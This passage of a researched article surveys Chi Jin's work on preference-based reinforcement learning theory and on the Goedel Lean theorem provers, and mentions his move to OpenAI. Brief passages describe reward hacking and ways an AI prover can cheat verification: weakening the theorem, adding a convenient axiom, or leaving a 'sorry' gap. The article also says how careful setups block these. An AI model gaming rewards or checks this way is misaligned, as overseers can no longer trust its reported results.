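The function σ turns the difference in reward between two trajectories into the probability that a rater prefers the first. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. A learner that knows σ can also infer the difference from raters' choices. If they choose one trajectory over the other 73 percent of the time, its reward is about 1 higher.

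Wang and colleagues built a "preference-to-reward interface" that sits between the raters and an ordinary RL algorithm:

1. Run a random policy once to get a reference trajectory, and start with a set of candidate reward functions.
2. When the RL algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, check how much better or worse than the reference each remaining candidate rates it.
3. If the candidates nearly agree, return their answer without asking anyone.
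4. Otherwise, have raters compare the trajectory with the reference many times, convert the share of wins into a reward, and drop the candidates that no longer fit.

If the RL algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs no more episodes than it would with the true rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward function is to learn, not on how many episodes the algorithm runs. Asking people about every episode would also work, but training would have to wait for their answers. Learning the full reward function beforehand, as developers of language models often do, requires a good collection of examples, and gathering one can be as hard as the original RL problem.

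People may still have to make many comparisons. For a small tabular problem with S states, A actions and H steps, the bounds are about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(κ²ε²) comparisons, where κ is the smallest slope of σ. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the bound on comparisons is over a thousand times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the interface can require many comparisons, and modified OMLE to learn directly from preferences with fewer comparisons.

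The slope matters because the method learns from disagreement. Suppose raters always prefer a great result to a decent one and a decent result to a bad one, and the learner must choose between a certain decent result and an even chance of great or bad. The gamble is better if the three results are worth 1, 0 and −0.5, since it averages 0.25, but worse if they are worth 0.5, 0 and −1, since it then averages −0.25. Both sets of values fit the raters' choices, so no number of comparisons can show which is right. When raters sometimes disagree, the frequency of disagreement shows how far apart the results are in value.

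In the Bradley–Terry model, the slope becomes tiny when rewards differ widely. For a difference of 10, it is about 0.000045, which makes the factor 1/κ² nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a finer analysis could avoid this exponential growth. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) changes how the learner explores to address a closely related problem, in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

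#### When no reward fits

Preferences can also run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C as follows:

- Rater 1: A, B, C
- Rater 2: B, C, A
- Rater 3: C, A, B

Suppose three raters each have consistent preferences, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majority preferences, a reward function would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The cycle comes only from combining the raters' preferences. This is called the Condorcet paradox, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses it for language models. Experiments have also found cycles in the preferences of individuals.

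Since there may be no best answer, Wang and colleagues looked for the von Neumann winner, a possibly random policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. In the example, it picks each answer a third of the time. Against A, it ties when it picks A, wins with probability 1/3 when it picks B and wins with probability 2/3 when it picks C, for an average of exactly 1/2. Always answering A would lose to C two times in three. Formally, the winner solves

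max over π of min over π′ of E[M(τ, τ′)]

where M(τ, τ′) is the probability that raters prefer τ, produced by π, to τ′, produced by π′. A solution always exists, as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also notes. It has to be random whenever no single answer beats or ties every other, so a language model trained this way may answer the same question differently each time.

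The second reduction treats the formula as a two-player game. Wang and colleagues give each player a separate copy of the environment, and neither player sees the other's copy. Raters compare the two trajectories, and the player whose trajectory they prefer wins. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, both players' policies are von Neumann winners.

The method for finding the equilibrium depends on what raters look at. If they judge only the final state, such as how clean a robot left the kitchen, each player can run an existing algorithm for MDPs whose rewards change from episode to episode. The winner of each comparison gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. With a table of states, this takes about S²AH³/ε² episodes, and the computation is efficient. With linear features, the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 128 instead of 4. If raters judge the whole trajectory,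 the players can use a version of OMLE, whose computing time remains a problem.

Even when a reward exists, the von Neumann winner doesn't always maximize it. For example, a gamble might beat a safe option by 3 points 60 percent of the time and fall short by 10 points otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gamble wins about 57 percent of comparisons, although it scores 2.2 points lower than the safe option on average. Finding the winner and maximizing reward are the same goal if actions have no random consequences. Wang and colleagues left open whether ordinary single-player RL could find the winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* describes how researchers have since applied the game approach to language models, under the name Nash learning from human feedback. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise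 preferences into payoffs can guarantee in general that the game's only equilibrium is a chosen target policy.

#### What the theorems leave out

The hidden-reward theorem assumes that the true reward is among the initial candidates and that raters follow it apart from random noise. If raters consistently prefer confident mistakes to cautious correct answers, the reward inferred from their choices favors confident mistakes, and the theorem guarantees a policy that makes such mistakes. The theorem also assumes that repeated comparisons of the same pair are independent, but a person who is asked the same question twice will probably repeat the first answer.

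In reward hacking, a system finds outputs that score well under the learned reward but people don't want. The interface guards against this by collecting more comparisons where the candidate rewards disagree, but this fails if they are all wrong in the same way. The bounds on the number of comparisons also depend on how complex the candidate rewards are. Wang and colleagues give useful bounds for tables and linear functions, but not for the large neural networks that score language models' answers.

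Later theory has examined exploration and computing time. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that a learner doesn't always need optimism and can act on its current best estimates under either kind of preference. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi studied language models that start from a pretrained base model and proved that computing time depends on coverage, which measures how much rarer good answers are in the base model than in the best policy. If the best policy almost always gives a certain answer and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, training may require about a million samples, even if very few of them need human feedback. The exact bound is the smaller of this coverage number and a quantity that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Wang and colleagues'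 conclusion therefore holds for the amount of data needed, but the computation can be infeasible with either rewards or preferences.

### The group and the course

Qinghua Liu co-wrote the papers on V-learning, Bellman eluder dimension, OMLE and RLHF, and did part of the work on *Optimistic MLE* as an intern at DeepMind. Yuanhao Wang co-wrote the papers on V-learning, equal share and RLHF, and Tiancheng Yu of MIT co-wrote the V-learning paper. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind and the University of Alberta worked on both OMLE papers, and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google Research India, a co-author since Jin's Berkeley years, worked on the second. Yu Bai and Jin developed one of the first two provably efficient methods for learning Markov games. In applied work, Zihan Ding, Jin and others used human preferences to train robot hands to move more naturally.

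Jin taught much of this theory in ECE 524, which he offered in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Jin (2025) describes the course as "mostly about theorems and proofs." It starts with small MDPs, exploration and lower bounds, then covers policy optimization and large state spaces. In 2020, students could earn a tenth of their grade by writing up lecture notes, which Jin (2020) posted online. Liu was the teaching assistant in 2022, and Wenzhe Li, a co-author of the equal-share paper, held the role in 2025.

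On November 7, 2025, Jin announced that three of his postdocs and graduate students were leaving for industry. Ding went to ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and Ahmed Khaled went to Google. Yong Lin, the first author of the Goedel-Prover papers, joined the AI company Thinking Machines. There is little public information about where other former members of Jin's group went.

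## Language models, theorem proving and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 Jin's work shifted from learning theory to training language models that prove theorems. An early sign was a paper on mathematical problem solving that appeared in September 2024, just after his summer at DeepMind in London. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the lead author, Wei Xiong, did the work there as an intern. But the paper lists Jin under Princeton, so it may not have resulted from his visit.

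### Math agents trained on preferences

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained language models to solve problems over several turns. In each turn, the model writes a step of reasoning and usually some code, and an interpreter runs the code and returns the result. They treated this as an MDP in which the state is everything written so far. As in Jin's 2023 RLHF paper, the model learned from comparisons between whole trajectories, but people didn't have to make the comparisons because the training problems had known answers. A solution with the right final answer was ranked above one with a wrong answer.

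Training went in rounds. The current model wrote new solutions, the researchers paired better ones with worse ones, and they adjusted the model to make the better one in each pair more likely. This direct method skips the separate reward model of ordinary RLHF. The goal was to maximize

E[u(x, y) − η Σ KL(π_h ‖ π_ref,h)]

Here u(x, y) is the value of solution y to problem x, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. The second term penalizes the model at each turn for drifting from a reference model, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The main change from the method for ordinary chat was to exclude the interpreter's output from the training signal, since the model didn't generate it.

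A version of Google's Gemma model with 7 billion parameters improved from 77.5 to 83.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. A newer 9-billion-parameter model started higher and gained less, 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH. These are useful gains for models already trained on worked solutions, but the reward is imperfect because, as Xiong and colleagues noted, faulty reasoning can still end in the right answer. Jin's next project avoided this problem by relying on Lean, which checks every step of a proof.

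### Goedel-Prover: learning from its own checked proofs

The obstacle was a shortage of examples. Lean Workbook, a public collection of 140,000 formal statements, had proofs for only 15,700 of them. Problems in ordinary language were plentiful, so Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, translated them by machine. The team of eleven, with Jin as last author, released its model, code and data in February 2025. It worked as follows:

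1. Train two "formalizers," language models that translate a problem into a Lean statement. One learned from Lean Workbook and the other from 170,000 translations by Anthropic's Claude, so the two wrote in different styles.
2. Run both on 928,000 problems, mostly from a public collection called Numina.
3. Discard translations that Lean can't read, and use another language model to discard those that don't match the original problem.
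4. Have an existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, write 16 proofs for each statement, and keep one that Lean accepts.
5. Train a new prover on the accepted proofs, let it attempt the statements again, add its new proofs to the collection and repeat.

The third step left two good translations for 760,000 problems and one for another 123,000, for a total of 1.64 million statements. Researchers call the last two steps expert iteration. The loop works because each prover proves some statements that the previous one could not, and Lean keeps wrong proofs out of the training data. On the *Goedel-Prover* project page, Lin, Tang and colleagues list 72,400 proofs of the translated statements in the data for the first round and 915,700 by the eighth, partly because more statements were added along the way. In each round, writing the proofs took 6 hours on 64 high-end graphics chips, and verifying them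 took 10 hours on 8,000 ordinary processors.

The main test was miniF2F, whose test half has 244 problems at high-school level, some from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). With 32 attempts per problem (pass@32), Goedel-Prover solved 57.6 percent, against 50.0 percent for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The older model reached 54.9 percent with 3,200 attempts per problem, so the new training data helped more than making 100 times as many attempts. On ProofNet, which draws on undergraduate textbooks, Goedel-Prover scored slightly lower than the older model, at 15.2 percent against 16.0 percent.

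PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, was much harder. Goedel-Prover solved 7 of its 644 problems at pass@512, which was enough for first place on the public leaderboard in early 2025.

### Version 2: easier problems, error messages and averaging

Six months later a larger team released Goedel-Prover-V2, which also appeared at ICLR 2026. Jin was again the last author and was one of eleven core contributors. The team first worked on translating problems into formal statements. Human reviewers had checked a sample of the statements that version 1 failed to prove and found that more than 80 percent were wrongly formalized, so many of the failures were probably due to the translation. A new formalizer that reasons before it writes produced acceptable translations for 228 of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for a rival.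 *Goedel-Prover-V2* presents three further ideas as its main innovations.

The first was to make practice problems of the right difficulty. A model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. When the prover failed, the team used a Lean command to extract the unfinished goals from its attempt and turned them into separate, usually easier problems. Such a goal might be false, so they also added its negation. They also had a general language model write simpler variants of unsolved problems and harder variants of solved ones. During RL, they trained only on problems that the model solved at least once but no more than 75 percent of the time.

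The second was self-correction from Lean's error messages, with up to two revisions per attempt in the main tests. This raised the larger model's miniF2F score at pass@32 from 88.1 to 90.4 percent. The comparison isn't quite even, because an attempt with corrections can use 40,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 30,000. But doubling the number of attempts without correction reached only 89.8 percent, so revising was the better use of computing time. Performance dropped significantly when the team hid the error messages and just asked for another try.

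The third idea addressed a side effect of training. As training went on, the model more often succeeded on its first attempt but gained less from further ones, because its attempts became too similar. An extreme case shows how the two can diverge. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50 percent at both pass@1 and pass@32. A model with a 10 percent chance on every problem scores only 10 percent at pass@1 but about 97 percent at pass@32. The remedy was to average the trained model's parameters θ with those of the model it started from, θ₀:

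(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

An intermediate mixture gave the best results over many attempts.

The table compares the two versions with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the leading open model before version 2. The numbers beginning with B are billions of parameters.

| Model | miniF2F, pass@32 | PutnamBench, of 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover, version 1 | 57.6% | 7 at pass@512 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 82.4% | 22 at pass@32; 47 at pass@1024 |
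| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 84.6% | not reported |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 43 at pass@32 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, with self-correction | 90.4% | 57 at pass@32; 86 at pass@184 |

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved its record 86 problems at pass@184, not pass@192. The paper's results table lists a budget of 192 for a different model, Kimina-Prover-7B-Distill, which solved 10 problems. The abstract of the *Goedel-Prover-V2* conference version also gives 184, as does *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), a later system that uses Goedel-Prover-V2 to write its proofs.

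The smaller model beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 80 times its size. But version 2 learned its first proofs, and many of its corrections, from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The result shows that a small model can learn from a large one and then surpass it in Lean, though the large one may still have been necessary. Version 2 was not the best prover overall. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which is not public and probably used far more computing power, solved 331 PutnamBench problems at about the same time.

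On October 1, 2025, Jin praised Hilbert, a system from another group that combined Google's Gemini 2.5 with Goedel-Prover-V2. Hilbert used Gemini, a general-purpose model, to break a theorem into parts and reached 70.0 percent on PutnamBench. Provers seemed to have been held back more by planning the proof than by writing the individual steps. Both of the 2026 systems from Jin's group start by breaking up the problem.

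### Proving programs correct

Goedel-Code-Prover, from March 2026, proves that computer programs do what they should. Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. If P describes the allowed inputs and Q the required result, the theorem to prove about a program C is

∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x))

A program might, for example, be required to take a list in which one number appears once and every other number twice, and return the number that appears once. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prove that a program meets such a requirement by splitting the theorem into smaller lemmas and then proving each one. Zenan Li of ETH Zürich and Ziran Yang of Princeton led the work, and Jin was the last author.

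The central idea is a score for judging a split before spending effort on its proofs. A split gets zero unless Lean confirms that the lemmas together imply the theorem and random tests find no counterexample to any lemma. Otherwise its score is

r = max(1 − d̄/d(G), 0)

where d(G) counts the operators in the original goal, such as "and," "for all" or a list operation, and d̄ is a smoothed maximum of the same count over the lemmas. The theorem in the example has 18 operators, and one split produces lemmas with 7 and 8. With the smoothing constant set to 1, d̄ is about 8.3 and the score about 0.54. Counting operators is a crude measure of difficulty, but it takes almost no time to compute, and the same score serves as the reward in training and as the guide during search.

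Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0 percent of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, 2.6 times as many as the best competitor. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison doesn't control for computing effort, since the competitors had 128 attempts at a complete proof, while Goedel-Code-Prover searched step by step with feedback.

### Goedel-Architect

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) uses a procedure built around DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model that anyone can download, instead of training a special prover. Jin's part is hard to judge. He is fifteenth of seventeen authors, Jui-Hui Chung and Ziyang Cai are joint first authors, and Liam Fowl and Sanjeev Arora are joint last authors.

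The procedure begins with a blueprint, a network of definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem. The model tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel, using only the earlier results that the blueprint allows for each. It then revises the whole blueprint based on the failures. It splits lemmas that look true but too hard into smaller ones. If it proves a lemma false, the counterexample shows what to repair.

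The blueprint for one 1971 Putnam problem included the claim that a non-decreasing function on the whole numbers satisfying f(mn) = f(m)f(n) must be a power function, such as f(n) = n². The model disproved it with the function that is always zero. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1, which rules out that function. The model disproved at least one blueprint claim on 292 of the 672 problems then in PutnamBench.

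Goedel-Architect solved 508 of them, or 75.6 percent, for $294 in computing fees, about 44 cents per problem. Chung and colleagues list version 2 at 13.0 percent. They estimate that a single run of Hilbert would cost about $163,000. Goedel-Architect reached 88.8 percent when given proofs in ordinary language as a guide for the harder problems, which cost another $986.

Chung and colleagues report their 75.6 percent as pass@1, but each attempt is one blueprint with up to 16 revisions, and the first blueprints alone solved only 29.8 percent. Their model was also newer and much larger than the one that scored 13.0 percent. To separate the effect of the model from that of the method, they tested a random sample of 200 problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its own solved 6.5 percent in 32 attempts at a complete proof. With Lean and a search tool for known theorems, it solved 54.5 percent, and with the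 full procedure it solved 76.0 percent. Most of the improvement thus came from tool use, and blueprints added a substantial further gain while using fewer tokens.

These scores are no longer near the top. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that the PutnamBench leaderboard had reached 100 percent by October 2026. Their system, EasyProver, solved 669 of 672 problems using an off-the-shelf Anthropic model with no extra training. It also settled every task in two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues had used. For a harder test, they generated new theorems about realistic programs, and EasyProver proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000. Outside the benchmarks, *Asking the Right Question* (2026) notes that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026.

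### What a checked proof guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions no matter how the proof was produced, so nobody has to trust the language model. According to Ganguly and colleagues, people still have to trust the statement, the permitted axioms and Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final check. The researchers also list ways an AI system can cheat, such as weakening the theorem, adding a convenient axiom or leaving a gap marked "sorry," Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A careful setup blocks all of these by fixing the statement in advance and inspecting the finished file.

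No such setup catches mistranslated statements, which are easy to write. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and the rule a − b + b = a fails for a = 2 and b = 3. A translator who overlooks this can turn a true theorem into a false one that no prover can prove. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them and the trivial proof looks like a success. Lin and colleagues at first counted eight PutnamBench problems as solved by version 1, but dropped one after learning from the benchmark's creators that its Lean statement was wrong.

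Programs raise the same difficulty. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, one of the three benchmarks used to test Goedel-Code-Prover, and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. Goedel-Code-Prover had proved 54.0 percent of the CLEVER tasks. Those proofs are valid, but some may show only that a program meets a flawed specification.

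*Asking the Right Question* concludes that as machine-made arguments exceed what experts can review, people's remaining task is to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. This is far less work than checking a long proof, though the CLEVER audit suggests that people often get it wrong.

### Games and markets

Jin's group also built agents for games, where the earlier theory of opponents and hidden information applies more directly. PokéChamp (2025) plays Pokémon battles using a language model inside a minimax search, which looks for the move that holds up best against the opponent's strongest reply. The battles are partially observable as well as competitive, because a player doesn't know everything about the other team. In May 2025 Jin announced that NeurIPS had accepted the group's Pokémon competition, with one track for battles between players and another for finishing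 the game quickly.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) shifted the setting from games to marketplaces. It studies economic alignment among AI agents, which broadly means whether agents that trade with one another behave in ways that benefit the market as a whole.

### OpenAI and public statements about AI

Jin has described his group's recent aim as building "grounded and verifiable AI systems." The Goedel projects fit that description because Lean can verify the proofs they produce.

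On July 30, 2025, shortly after that year's IMO, Jin compared formal and informal approaches in a post on X. He noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal standard with proofs in natural language, while ByteDance in 2025 and DeepMind's AlphaProof in 2024 had earned medals with formal methods, using Lean and specialized tools for geometry. The informal approach had advanced quickly. According to Google DeepMind statements quoted by Simon Willison, in 2024 people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 model used no tools, but human graders still had to read its proofs, whereas Lean checks formal proofs automatically.

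Jin moved to OpenAI in January 2026, which changed his work more than his earlier visit to DeepMind had. He wrote that he was "working on building AGI," or artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His profile lists him as a researcher and names no project. The two Goedel papers from 2026 list him under Princeton, so they don't show what he does at OpenAI. There is no public evidence that he contributed to the company's mathematical results.

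Jin has made no known public statements on AI risk, safety or regulation. His interest in verifiable systems concerns whether their output is correct, and his views on those subjects can't be inferred from that interest or from his choice of employer.
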